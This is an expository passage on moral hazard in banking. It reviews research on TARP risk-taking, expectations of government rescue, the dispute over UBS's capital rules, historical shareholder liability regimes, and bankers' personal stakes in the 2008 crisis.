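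Moral hazard is one explanation. A bank that has received help once may reasonably expect it again, while a bank that was refused has learned not to expect it. The share of risky mortgages rose at approved banks and fell at refused ones, so the gap probably reflects both more risk-taking at the approved banks and more caution at the refused ones.

Political pressure could also explain the increase in risk, since officials wanted the rescued banks to lend in a recession. Duchin and Sosyura checked this by looking at banks that were approved for the money but never took it. These banks owed the government nothing, yet they increased their risk about as much as the banks that took it. Banks also didn't become more cautious after paying the money back. Approved banks later had larger losses on their loans and investments, which suggests they hadn't simply bought risky assets while they were cheap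 in the crisis.

Selection is harder to rule out because Treasury officials chose which banks to approve, and they may have approved banks that were heading for trouble anyway. Duchin and Sosyura addressed this by using banks' local ties to members of the House finance committees. Banks with these ties were more likely to win approval, for reasons that presumably had nothing to do with their loans. The method fails if well-connected banks had always expected favors and behaved differently. Duchin and Sosyura also matched approved and refused banks by financial condition and found similar results.

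In *The Effect of TARP on Bank Risk-Taking*, a Federal Reserve paper, Black and Hazelwood studied large and small banks separately, using the banks' own risk ratings of 187,761 new business loans. The ratings ranged from minimal risk to already causing concern. Relative to banks outside the program, the risk of new loans rose at large TARP banks, those with more than $10 billion in assets, and fell at small ones. The large banks did not lend more, so it is unlikely that they were taking risks to revive the economy as officials had asked. Black and Hazelwood suggest moral hazard as an explanation. Large banks had better reason to expect another rescue. Duchin and Sosyura also found the greatest increase in risk at larger banks.

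The sample contains only seven small TARP banks, so the finding about them is fragile. The lenders also rated their own loans, and loan officers in the pay experiment gave the same loans safer ratings when they were paid more for approving loans. If bankers at rescued banks similarly rated loans as safer than they were, the true rise in risk was larger than the measured one.

In *Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?*, Berger, Roman and Sedunov (2017) view TARP more favorably. They estimated each listed bank's contribution to systemic risk, roughly how much capital it would lack if the whole market crashed, rather than looking at individual loans. Banks that received TARP money came to contribute less than other banks did, mainly because the new capital gave them a larger cushion against losses. The benefit was greatest at larger and safer banks in healthier local economies.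 It was fairly short-lived and may have reversed later.

A bank can hold more capital and still make riskier loans. Suppose its capital rises from 5 to 8 while its loss in a bad year rises from 6 to 7. It is taking more risk, but it would now survive the bad year. The findings on overall risk still conflict, because Duchin and Sosyura found that the approved banks' overall default risk had gone up. The conflict may partly reflect how risk is measured. Berger and colleagues rely on the market value of a bank's shares, which rises if investors expect the state to protect shareholders next time, making the bank look safer.

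Berger and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't capture effects on every bank at once, such as a stronger general belief in future rescues. This is a serious gap for studying moral hazard. If the bailout led all large banks to expect a rescue, recipients and non-recipients would both have taken larger risks, and subtracting one group from the other would remove the shared increase.

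Expecting a rescue also affects risk-taking differently from receiving one. Berger and colleagues cite a German study by Dam and Koetter, in which banks took more risk when a bailout was more probable, and another study, in which banks that had received capital support took less. Unlike a bank that only hopes for a rescue, a rescued bank has new capital to lose and is often closely supervised.

### Why a promise of no rescue is hard to believe

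A government can't end the expectation of a rescue simply by announcing that it will never save a bank again. If creditors believed the announcement, they would charge banks for risk. But suppose a large bank gets into trouble anyway, and its failure would cost the economy 200 while a rescue would cost the state 30. The government would then have a strong reason to rescue it. Creditors can work this out in advance, so they don't believe the announcement. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

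The government does have a reason to keep its word, since a rescue encourages banks to gamble later. But ministers would have to value that future harm at 170, and they may be out of office by then. In September 2008 the American government let Lehman fail, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. Duffie thinks creditors were right to believe the spillovers would be large. Nobody had developed a safe way to wind up a bank of Lehman's size, so its failure was bound to be enormously expensive and to spread.

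A bank that isn't large may still be rescued if many others are failing too. A government that would let one medium-sized bank fail may not dare to let thirty fail in the same week, so each bank is safer from failure if it takes the same risks as the others. Duchin and Sosyura found a hint of this in banks approved for government aid, which added risk mainly through assets that would lose value in a general downturn, when a rescue is most likely.

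Writing the promise into law helps only a little, because a legislature can change the law and most governments have emergency powers. Lowering the 200 is more effective. If an orderly failure cost the economy 20, the government would prefer it to a rescue, and creditors could work that out. Since 2008 regulators have made large banks hold more capital, draw up plans for their own liquidation and issue bonds that absorb losses when the bank fails. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, concluded in a 2021 evaluation that such reforms had made large banks sturdier and easier to wind up, though gaps remained.

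### How far the expectation has fallen

Creditors charge a bank less interest when they think the state is more likely to rescue it. Suppose a bank has a 1 percent chance of becoming insolvent in a given year, and creditors would then lose 60 percent of their money without a rescue. If creditors see a 20 percent chance of no rescue, they need an extra 0.12 percentage points of interest to cover the risk. If they see a 50 percent chance, they need 0.30 points, even though the bank is no more likely to fail. A researcher who can estimate the chance of insolvency can therefore use the interest rate to estimate how likely creditors think a rescue is.

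*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) studies the American banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. After allowing for the risk of insolvency, these banks paid roughly 170 percent more for wholesale debt after the 2008 crisis than before it. According to the Australian National University, where two of the three economists work, the data run from 2001 to 2022, and the implied chance that the government would not rescue such a bank's creditors more than doubled.

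The result is striking because many people had expected the bailouts of 2008 to strengthen the belief in rescues. But it depends on how well the researchers measured the risk of insolvency. Investors learned from the crisis that a bank's accounts can hide a great deal. If they now demand more interest because they trust the accounts less, some of the apparent evidence for a weaker belief in rescues actually reflects a higher perceived chance of failure.

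The data also end shortly before March 2023, when depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000. On March 12 the American authorities promised to repay in full all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York. Shareholders and some bondholders got no protection. Neither bank was on the list of globally important ones, so the episode doesn't refute Berndt and colleagues, who studied other banks and another kind of creditor. But it suggested to large depositors that their money may be safe even in a medium-sized bank, and depositors who believe that have no reason to look into the bank's risks.

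A week later the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, which was on the list. Swiss authorities had prepared a plan for winding up the bank at its bondholders' expense but decided not to use it. Credit Suisse's shareholders received about 3 billion francs in UBS shares, a fraction of their shares' former value. Holders of its riskiest bonds, called Additional Tier 1 (AT1), lost about 16 billion francs. Depositors and ordinary bondholders lost nothing. The state offered to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and supported large central-bank loans. UBS gave up the loss guarantee that August without drawing on it. The rescue therefore looked inexpensive in retrospect, which makes it even harder to believe a government that says it will not rescue the next bank.

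### The dispute over UBS

The takeover left Switzerland with a single giant bank. Business Day's *Switzerland softens proposed UBS capital rules but keeps key demand* (2026), a Reuters report, puts UBS's balance sheet at about twice the size of the Swiss economy. The Swiss government could hardly let a bank that size fail, but it might struggle to pay for a rescue. It announced tougher rules in 2025 and sent parliament a bill in April 2026 that would make UBS put more of its owners' money at risk.

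The argument is mostly about how much capital UBS must hold against its foreign subsidiaries, which is currently 60 percent of their value. Suppose the parent bank values a foreign unit at $10 billion and funds it with $6 billion of capital and $4 billion of debt. If it has to sell the unit for $2 billion in a crisis, it loses $8 billion. The $6 billion covers most of that loss, but the other $2 billion must come out of the capital that supports the bank's other business. Swissinfo's *UBS Faces $20 Billion Hike in Capital Needs as Swiss Split Grows* explains that Credit Suisse had a similar weakness, because it couldn't sell troubled foreign units without severely damaging the parent's solvency. The Swiss government therefore wants UBS to back 100 percent of the subsidiaries' value with core capital, the kind that absorbs losses first.

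A higher capital requirement has an advantage over a promise of no rescue, because it works whether or not anybody believes the promise. Owners of the small bank chose the safe plan once they had enough of their own money in it, even though the state stood behind the depositors. Duchin and Sosyura's evidence is a reason for some caution, since the approved American banks took more risk while their capital ratios improved. Supervisors therefore still have to look at what a bank buys, even when its owners have more money at stake.

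UBS calls the plan extreme and out of line with international practice. In December 2025, some members of parliament proposed letting UBS use AT1 bonds for part of the backing, which would cost it less. The government replied that those bonds don't absorb losses well enough. According to Business Day, UBS has considered moving its headquarters abroad. That would rid Switzerland of the risk, but it could give the bank's creditors a richer state to count on for a rescue.

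In September 2026 the upper house voted 29 to 16 to require 90 percent backing. UBS estimated that this would take about $16 billion of extra core capital and complained that the decision "fails to address the root causes of the Credit Suisse collapse", according to Anews' *Swiss upper house backs tougher capital requirements for UBS* (2026). In November a lower-house committee supported the same figure by 13 votes to 12, after rejecting the government's proposed 100 percent by 17 to 7, according to Realtid's *Bakslag för UBS*. The full lower house planned to take up the bill on December 16, and any change would send it back to the upper house and delay the outcome into 2027.

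## Do bankers take fewer risks when they are liable for the losses?

The Swiss plan would make UBS's owners put up more money before anything goes wrong. Nineteenth-century liability rules instead made bank shareholders pay after a failure. If bankers gamble because somebody else bears the loss, they should gamble less when more of it falls on them. The older rules make it possible to test this.

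### When shareholders could lose everything they owned

Shareholders in many British banks had unlimited liability. If a bank could not pay its debts, its shareholders had to pay them out of their own property, however little they had invested.

In June 1878 the City of Glasgow Bank, which had the third-largest branch network in the United Kingdom, announced a healthy dividend and claimed £1.5 million of owners' equity, about 13 percent of its assets. It closed in October, and accountants found that it owed £5.2 million more than it owned. Button, Knott and colleagues describe in *Desperate adventurers and men of straw* how the liquidators collected the money from shareholders, so that depositors lost nothing. They first demanded £500 per share, more than four times what a teacher earned in a year. Only a third of the shareholders could pay that in full, so the liquidators demanded another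 £2,250 per share, and the same third covered almost three quarters of the shortfall.

The shareholders were liable together, so how much each could lose depended on how rich the others were. The Caledonian Bank, a small bank in the north of Scotland, was the registered owner of £400 of the Glasgow bank's shares, held as security for a loan to a whisky distillery. Its own shareholders became alarmed and began to sell. The liquidators did not want poorer people to buy those shares, so they forced the Caledonian to stop trading. It turned out to owe only £11,000, but the stoppage cost it nearly another £63,000.

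This liability did not make the Glasgow bank careful. Four borrowers accounted for three quarters of its loans, and their collateral fell £4.3 million short of what they owed. The directors, who were themselves heavily in debt to the bank, hid the losses with false accounts and later went to prison. One plausible reason is that liability deters people only up to the limit of their wealth. Once the hidden losses exceeded what the directors could pay, losing another million cost them nothing more, and propping up the borrowers was their best chance of escape.

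The failure led to the Companies Act of 1879, which opened the way to limited liability for all bank shareholders. Under unlimited liability, a teacher with one share could lose her savings without ever having seen a loan file, and much of the liability fell on people like her who could not have prevented the losses. *The case for tiered liability* reports that people at the time discussed relieving these outsiders while keeping a heavier liability for insiders, who knew what a bank was doing and controlled its decisions. Lawmakers rejected the idea for reasons that the paper considers overstated.

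*The death blow to unlimited liability in Victorian Britain* (Acheson and Turner, 2008) found no support for the popular claims that the collapse revealed that many bank shareholders had very modest means, or that frightened investors everywhere then dumped their shares.

Extended liability faded slowly. Turner (2024), in *Why did shareholder liability disappear?*, traces its decline at British insurance companies, which had the right to demand further payments from their shareholders. In 1880 the average shareholder was liable for another £5.67 for every £1 paid in. By 1930 the figure was £1.39, and by 1975 no company had extended liability. The liability had been credible. At one large insurer with quadruple liability, the shareholders had more than enough wealth to pay. But investors wanted a higher return for bearing the risk, and as companies grew, customers no longer needed the extra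 reassurance. Turner suspects the same of British banks, which, according to the LSE, ended the last of their shareholders' extended liability in the mid-1950s.

Most of these companies had accepted the liability voluntarily. That fits Jensen and Meckling's argument that owners gain if they can convince their creditors that they will be careful.

### A test based on wedding dates

Most American banks had a milder rule called double liability. If a bank failed, a shareholder who had paid in $100 lost it and could have to pay up to another $100 toward the bank's debts. The Comptroller of the Currency enforced the rule strictly at national banks, and shareholders who knew that a bank was insolvent could not escape liability by selling their shares. Even so, the Comptroller collected only 41 percent of the $6.8 million he demanded in the 1870s, because some shareholders were insolvent and others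 had disappeared.

In the earlier example of the small bank, a charge of this size was slightly too small to deter the gamble, so we can't tell from theory alone whether it worked in practice. Comparing banks with different rules isn't enough either, because bankers who are willing to take more risk may choose the more lenient rule. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, solved this problem by using the wedding dates of bank presidents in New England.

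Under the common law, a woman's movable property became her husband's when she married, and his creditors could take it. Between 1844 and 1862, the six New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws covered only new marriages, because the US Constitution does not let states impair existing contracts. Years later, two bank presidents in the same county could therefore own the same number of shares and have the same regulator, but creditors could take the wife's property only from the one who had married before the law passed.

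Suppose a president has $40,000 in his bank's shares and $10,000 elsewhere, and his wife has $50,000. If the bank fails, his shares become worthless and he owes another $40,000. A couple who married before the law must pay all of it and keep $20,000. A couple who married afterwards pay only the $10,000 he has left and keep her $50,000.

These banks suit the question well because they had no deposit insurance and were too small to expect a rescue. Their presidents received fixed salaries without bonuses or options, and in the banks with surviving records, the typical president owned 12 percent of the shares. Koudijs and colleagues estimate that if wives held half of the household's property, a bank failure would have threatened the wife's share in 55 percent of cases.

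Elijah Drew, who founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872, had married his second wife a few months after Massachusetts passed its law. She inherited $250,000, while his own assets were mostly mortgaged real estate. The bank examiner complained year after year about low reserves and creative bookkeeping. One large loan that Drew had presented as safe commercial paper turned out to depend on land speculation in Houston. When the bank collapsed in 1877, the Comptroller claimed $140,000 from Drew but recovered nothing. Mrs. Drew had promised to support the bank to save her husband's reputation, but changed her mind when she learned how much it had lost.

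Koudijs and colleagues tested whether Drew was typical. They had full information for 413 of the 494 national banks active in New England in 1873, the year a financial panic started a five-year depression. The table shows how banks with a protected president, one who married after his state's law, differed from the others. The middle column compares banks in the same county, and the last compares banks in the same county whose presidents were also of similar age and first married at a similar age.

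| | Average bank | Protected president, same county | Same county, age and age at first marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities as a share of capital | 134% | +9.2 points | +7.8 points |
| Bad loans written down, as a share of all loans | Under 1% | −0.4 points | −0.5 points |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, as a share of all loans | 6% | +4.1 points | +2.8 points |
| Mortgages, as a share of all loans | 4% | +3.3 points | +2.0 points |
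| Total profit 1873–78, as a share of capital | 26% | −4.0 points | −4.9 points |
| Deposits, change 1873–78 | +1% | −12% | −13% |
| Loans, change 1873–78 | −10% | −8% | −11% |

Protected presidents borrowed somewhat more against their capital. Before the panic, they had no more overdue loans than other presidents, but they were less willing to write them down, which would usually have forced them to cut dividends. Instead they renewed the loans and hoped to be repaid. The write-down result is among the statistically weaker ones, partly because most banks wrote nothing down in a given year.

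National banks were not allowed to lend more than 10 percent of their paid-in capital to one person on personal security, or to make loans against real estate. Protected presidents' banks later turned out to hold far more of both kinds of loan, although a mortgage was not always a violation, since a bank could accept one as extra security for a loan that had gone wrong. When the depression came, these banks earned less and lost more of their deposits.

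Higher borrowing explains little of this. Allowing for each bank's leverage in 1873 shrinks the later differences by only 6 to 13 percent. Most of the damage probably came from the choice of loans and from what the presidents did once the loans went bad.

The differences in leverage and later performance were largest among presidents whose wives came from relatively rich families. Moral hazard predicts this, because the law protected those men the most. The measure of family wealth is crude, though, because it uses the average real estate owned in 1850 by families with the same surname and state of birth.

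Selection could still explain the result, but only in an unusual form. Future bankers did not postpone their weddings until the laws had passed, and controlling for the wealth of both families did not change the effect on leverage. Banks with higher leverage were slightly more likely to appoint protected presidents, though the difference could easily be due to chance. When Koudijs and colleagues compared the same bank before and after a change of president, the effect on leverage was about half as large. Remarriage is a weaker point in the design. About 45 percent of protected presidents had remarried after a first wife's death, compared with 11 percent of the others. A wife's death is a matter of luck, but widowers who choose to remarry may be more hopeful than those who don't.

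Making bankers liable could have done harm if it had led them to refuse good projects, as the cautious bank owner did when she had to cover every loss. To check, Koudijs and colleagues looked at which of 912 manufacturers in 1870 had installed steam engines, a new technology that cost a lot up front. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to have steam engines, and it made no difference whether protected or unprotected presidents managed that capital. This suggests that liability did not stop bankers from funding good projects, but the evidence is limited because counties with more bank capital were also more urban, and a steam engine is only one of the things a firm might borrow for. The protected presidents' banks also cut their lending more after 1873, so firms may have lost in the slump whatever they gained from bolder bankers in the boom.

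### Neighboring states in the Great Depression

By 1930, shareholders of all national banks, and of state-regulated banks in 34 states, had double liability. Shareholders of state-regulated banks in nine other states had single liability, which is ordinary limited liability. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to study about 4,200 state-regulated banks in the Depression.

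Double liability adds nothing to a bank's resources until the bank fails, so if it helps banks survive, it must do so by changing how people behave. A capital requirement can't isolate the effect of incentives, because extra capital also absorbs losses.

The researchers compared banks of similar size in eight pairs of neighboring areas, such as Connecticut and Massachusetts or Alabama and Georgia. The two areas in each pair belonged to the same Federal Reserve district, and their national banks had failed at similar rates, which suggests that the Depression hit both about equally hard. They counted a bank as distressed if it closed permanently, temporarily suspended payments, was taken over or had to raise new capital after losses. They included takeovers because healthy banks rarely sold themselves in those years. In 84 percent of deals, the banks wrote down their capital.

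Between the end of 1928 and February 1933, just under 29 percent of the double-liability banks got into trouble, compared with 37 percent of the single-liability banks. The gap was 8.4 percentage points, so distress was 29 percent more common under single liability. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if liability made no difference. Most of the gap came from takeovers, which were 69 percent more common under single liability, and permanent closures, which were 20 percent more common.

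States that chose single liability might also have differed in other ways. National banks had double liability everywhere, so comparing them helps check for this. Subtracting the difference between national banks in the paired areas raises the estimated effect slightly, to about 10 points, but the estimate is less certain, and chance alone would produce one this large about one time in ten. Controlling for all the main differences in state banking rules at once reduces the effect to 6.3 points. With only 12 states in the sample, no statistical adjustment can rule out every other explanation.

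Oddly, the single-liability banks had not looked riskier in 1928. They had no more debt relative to their capital and held about as much cash. Aldunate and colleagues suggest that they had made riskier loans, which the published accounts would not show because several states lumped all loans and securities together. The American banks rescued in 2008 likewise took most of their extra risk within asset classes, which capital ratios do not measure. Single-liability owners may also have gambled to save their banks after the first losses of 1929, when double liability would still have given them something to lose.

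According to reports on closed banks, single-liability banks closed more often mainly because borrowers did not repay on time. Nervous depositors may also have fled banks whose owners were less liable, but heavy withdrawals mattered only about 30 percent as much. Aldunate and colleagues infer the risk-taking from the failures, because nobody observed the risky loans themselves. In New England, by contrast, examiners had found illegal loans on the books.

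### Depositors who stop watching

If shareholders must pay when a bank fails, depositors lose less and have less reason to monitor the bank. Suppose a depositor has $1,000 in a bank with a 4 percent chance of failing this year, and would lose 30 percent of her money if it did. Her expected loss is $12, so it is worth spending $10 to find out about the danger and withdraw her money. If payments from shareholders would cut her loss to 15 percent, her expected loss is only $6, and the $10 is no longer worth spending. A banker who knows that nobody is checking can then take more risk, although he would lose more himself if the bank failed.

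Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, looked for this effect by comparing state banks in New York, which had double liability, with those in New Jersey, which had single liability. They studied only members of the Federal Reserve System, which all faced the same capital and reserve requirements, and used the national banks in each state to control for local conditions.

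Anderson and colleagues found no sign that double liability made banks safer from 1925 to 1929. The double-liability banks even held slightly less cash and capital, though the difference may be chance. During the Depression, deposits shrank faster at the single-liability banks, by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months, in a period when the median bank's deposits shrank by 2.79 percent. This happened even though New Jersey's single-liability banks offered higher interest than its national banks. Anderson and colleagues conclude that double liability calmed depositors, and that this may have canceled out its effect on the owners.

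Single-liability banks failed more often, so Aldunate and colleagues think depositors may have made these withdrawals because the banks were in worse shape, not because depositors were watching more closely. Anderson and colleagues compared banks with similar accounts, but accounts would not have revealed a weak loan book. The higher interest rates fit both explanations, since depositors would want more interest for either less protection or more risk.

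Although the two studies reach different conclusions, both found that cash and capital in the 1920s looked much the same under either rule. Their findings differ on risks that don't show up in the accounts. On those risks, the evidence on failures is better, because it covers eight pairs of areas instead of one and measures the outcome that matters most. Double liability may well have made depositors less watchful, but if so, the owners' extra caution seems to have outweighed it.

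In New England, too, depositors had every reason to watch a bank president whose wife's money was out of their reach, but such presidents still took more risk. Moody Currier, president of the Amoskeag National Bank in New Hampshire, remarried after his state's law had passed and raised the interest on deposits to 6 percent to attract money. By 1873 he had increased the bank's loans and securities from 1.38 to 2.25 times its capital. His depositors started leaving around 1876, after the bank had reported bad debts equal to 21 percent of its 1873 capital, which was too late to restrain him.

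Studies of other periods are less consistent. Aldunate and colleagues cite Grossman, who found that states with single liability had more bank failures in normal years but fewer in crises, and Goodspeed, who found that single-liability banks were more likely to fail in the panic of 1837 but not in calmer times. Most of the older studies use averages for whole states or data from only a few dozen banks, so they deserve less weight than the comparisons of individual banks in New England and along state borders.

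Double liability did not survive the Depression. Many shareholders received demands for money when they were already in financial trouble, and many had taken no part in running the bank. Their resentment grew into a political movement. Once the federal government began insuring deposits in 1934, depositors no longer seemed to need the shareholders' money.

### Making managers pay today

Modern bankers often own a lot of their bank's stock, but shares alone do not recreate the old incentives. Koudijs and colleagues cite a study of the crisis of 1893, which found that banks were less likely to fail if their managers owned more shares. They also cite a study of the 2008 crisis, which found that banks did worse if their chief executives owned more shares. They suggest the difference arose because banks in the 1890s borrowed less and their shareholders had double liability. Shareholders who can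 lose more than the price of their shares have more reason to be cautious than those who own ordinary shares in a heavily indebted bank.

One substitute is to pay managers partly in debt. A chief executive whose company owes him a pension or deferred salary is one of its creditors, and may not be paid if it fails. A manager who owns 10 percent of the small bank's shares gains 0.3 on average from the gamble, because it raises the owners' average payoff from 7 to 10. But the gamble costs the creditors 7.5 on average, so if he also holds more than 4 percent of the bank's debt, he loses more than he gains and prefers the safe plan. This works only if nobody has guaranteed his part of the debt.

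Koudijs and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Wei and Yermack of American companies outside finance that were disclosing for the first time how much company debt their chief executives held. Where the chief executive turned out to hold more, the company's share price fell and its bonds rose. Investors evidently expected these executives to be more careful, at the shareholders' expense, though this doesn't prove that the executives were. Aldunate and colleagues cite a study of banks by Van Bekkum, in which managers who held more of this kind of debt took less risk.

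Fear of losing a job may have a similar effect. South Korea changed its bankruptcy law to let managers keep their jobs after their firm went bankrupt. Firms then took more risk, according to a study by Schoenherr that Koudijs and colleagues also cite.

Regulators have relied more on clawbacks and on deferral, in which a bank holds back part of a bonus for some years and can cancel it if losses appear. Both have the weaknesses described earlier. The loan officers responded less to pay that arrived later, and it is hard to tell from a fund manager's returns whether he has been skilled or lucky. Clawbacks also tend to cover wrongdoing but not bad bets. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 requires listed companies to recover bonuses based on misstated accounts, but it doesn't apply if a bank reports its profits correctly for five years and its loans then go bad.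 British rules also cover serious failures of risk management.

Taking money back can be difficult even after a disaster. In 2023 the Swiss government ordered Credit Suisse to cancel or reduce bonuses it still owed to about a thousand managers. A Swiss court ruled in 2025 that the order was unlawful.

Anderson and colleagues warn that clawbacks, like double liability, could make creditors less watchful by shifting losses away from them. The danger is probably small if only managers pay. An executive's bonus is tiny compared with a bank's debts, so clawing it back will hardly reassure major creditors, but it can be a large part of the executive's wealth. This is a good argument for the tiered liability that Britain rejected in 1879.

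Britain came closest to reviving personal liability in 2016, when its senior managers regime took effect. Each senior manager of a bank must have a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the areas it covers. A separate criminal offence, often called reckless misconduct, carries up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the manager took or agreed to a decision that caused the bank to fail, knew that it might do so, and behaved far below what anyone could reasonably expect.

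Nobody had faced trial for that offence by mid-2025, and fines on individuals under the wider regime have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and the bank cut his bonus by £500,000. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. Neither was fined for reckless lending. The lack of trials may mean either that the threat works or that it is too remote to matter. A good way to find out which would be to compare similar managers inside and outside the regime, but Britain applied the regime to all its banks on the same day.

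Several of these rules have since become looser. In July 2025, the British Treasury and regulators proposed simplifying the senior managers regime. In October, the regulators cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers' bonuses from seven years to four and let banks start paying the deferred part after one year instead of three. A shorter wait might make a manager more attentive to the bonus, but if a loan goes bad in the sixth year, the bank will already have paid the bonus. The Swiss government, by contrast, proposed its own senior managers regime in June 2025.

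### Who pays when a director loses in court

Directors can also face lawsuits from shareholders, creditors or the authorities that handle bank failures. In January 2025 the FDIC sued 17 former executives and directors of Silicon Valley Bank to recover losses it estimated at billions of dollars.

Most large companies buy insurance that pays their directors' legal costs and settlements in such cases. Suppose a director has a 1 percent chance of having to pay $5 million because of a risky strategy. Without insurance, that costs him $50,000 on average. If the company buys a policy that covers the whole sum, the shareholders pay the premium and he risks nothing. Many policies still cover directors when the company is bankrupt, which is when creditors are most likely to sue. In a search covering 1980 to 2005, the legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in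 which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs with their own money.

An insurer could restore some of the incentive by charging reckless boards more or by requiring a deductible that the directors pay themselves. Lawmakers have also made some losses uninsurable. Nobody can insure against prison, British regulators don't allow anyone to insure against their fines, and the American clawback rule forbids companies to compensate executives for the bonuses they return.

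The New England presidents had little access to general insurance against their losses. A wife's separate property was one of the few protections available, and even that changed how they ran their banks. A modern liability rule would probably have less effect on directors whose company could buy them insurance against it.

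## Why do people with much to lose still take ruinous risks?

New England's bank presidents were more careful when creditors could take their wives' money. In 2006, most of the people who ran large American banks had several years' pay tied up in their own bank's shares and options. By the same logic, they should have been very careful, but many of their banks got into serious trouble. Anyone who doubts that moral hazard explains disasters can argue that these bankers misjudged the danger rather than gambling with other people's money, since they lost their own money too.

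### What bank chiefs lost

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied the CEOs of 95 large American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. At the end of 2006, the median CEO held shares and options worth more than eight times his pay for that year. Over the next two years, the average CEO lost $31.5 million on his shares. The median loss was $5.1 million, far below the average because a few CEOs had enormous holdings.

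These chief executives could have sold their shares earlier, but more than three-quarters of them reported no sales. Many also held options they were free to exercise, and someone expecting a crash would have exercised them. American executives must report trades that protect them against a fall in their own company's shares, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none by these executives.

They also compared the banks with one another and found that those whose chiefs had more at stake did worse in the crisis. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the crisis came from chiefs having too little at stake. They measured a chief's stake as the dollars the chief gained when the share price rose by 1 percent. Where that figure was one standard deviation higher (a large but not unusual difference), the bank's share return in the crisis was 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and pay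 that rewarded volatility made no clear difference.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that bank CEOs took risks they believed were good for shareholders and for themselves, and that the risks turned out badly.

### Whose interests do shares protect?

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) describe the opposing view, that pay led executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. The chief executives' losses are good evidence against that view, but much weaker evidence against risk-shifting, from which shareholders expect to gain.

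The banks in the study had tangible equity averaging 6.7 percent of their assets, close to the 5 percent at the small bank in the earlier example, whose owners profited from a gamble that cost its depositors more. A chief with a larger stake in such a bank gains more from the gamble, so risk-shifting could produce the pattern that Fahlenbrach and Stulz found. They acknowledge that shares in an indebted bank behave like options, but point out that a chief with a fortune in the bank might prefer that it borrow less. The comparison can't show whether risk-shifting caused the pattern, because a chief who is very confident in his bank may both keep more of its shares and approve more of its loans.

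The losses also overstate how badly the chief executives fared. They are counted from the end of 2006, so they leave out whatever the executives had cashed in earlier. Nine of the ten top executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman made money overall when the longer period is counted. The average chief executive in the larger study started with $61.5 million in shares and lost $31.5 million, which left him with $30 million in shares or the proceeds of selling them.

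A bank chief executive who stayed out of mortgages in 2005 would have reported slower growth than his rivals. Fahlenbrach and Stulz raise the possibility that chief executives feared losing their jobs if their banks did not grow fast enough.

These arguments explain why a chief executive might have made the bet, but not why so few sold their shares in 2007. Some may have worried about insider-trading charges or about alarming the market. The beliefs of people in finance are easier to judge from purchases that had nothing to do with their employers.

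### What mortgage managers did with their own houses

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used public records to trace the homes bought and sold by 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitization, the business of packaging home loans into securities and trading them. They picked the managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference in Las Vegas. For comparison, they did the same for 400 analysts who followed large companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not practice real-estate law.

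Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold houses between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. The researchers focused on second homes and moves to more expensive houses, because people often buy a first home when they marry or have children, whatever they think of the market. The table gives yearly transactions per 100 homeowners.

| | Mortgage managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
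| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than the others in all three years. After adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, they made 6.8 more purchases per 100 owners than the analysts in 2005. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though their lead over the lawyers that year could be. The gap between managers and analysts was especially wide in Southern California, where the boom and crash were more extreme than in New York, but that comparison includes only 52 people. From 2000 to 2010, the managers did significantly worse on their homes than either other group.

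Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers bought houses more cautiously, relative to their incomes, than the others did. This makes it less likely that large bonuses led the managers to buy even though they expected prices to fall. The managers also sold many of these houses between 2007 and 2009, which suggests that they had expected the bonuses to continue.

The managers were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so we can't infer what they thought of subprime loans from their own homes. In emails that emerged in later lawsuits, some people in the business called their own securities garbage. A manager could have known that a borrower would never repay and still have expected the house to rise enough in value to cover the debt. Moral hazard would then explain why he passed a bad loan on to others, and a mistaken belief about house prices would explain why he did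 not expect it to ruin anyone. Cheng and colleagues think poor incentives and mistaken beliefs may have reinforced each other in this way.

The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that managers in the mortgage business foresaw a general collapse and carried on because others would bear the losses, but it doesn't show that the business was free of moral hazard.

### When stopping brings ruin too

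A mortgage manager could always decline to buy another house, but a leader who is losing a war may find peace as dangerous to him as defeat. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat a head of state as the agent of his citizens, who know much less about a foreign war than he does. In war, gambling for resurrection, the long-odds bet of someone already close to ruin, can lose lives as well as money.

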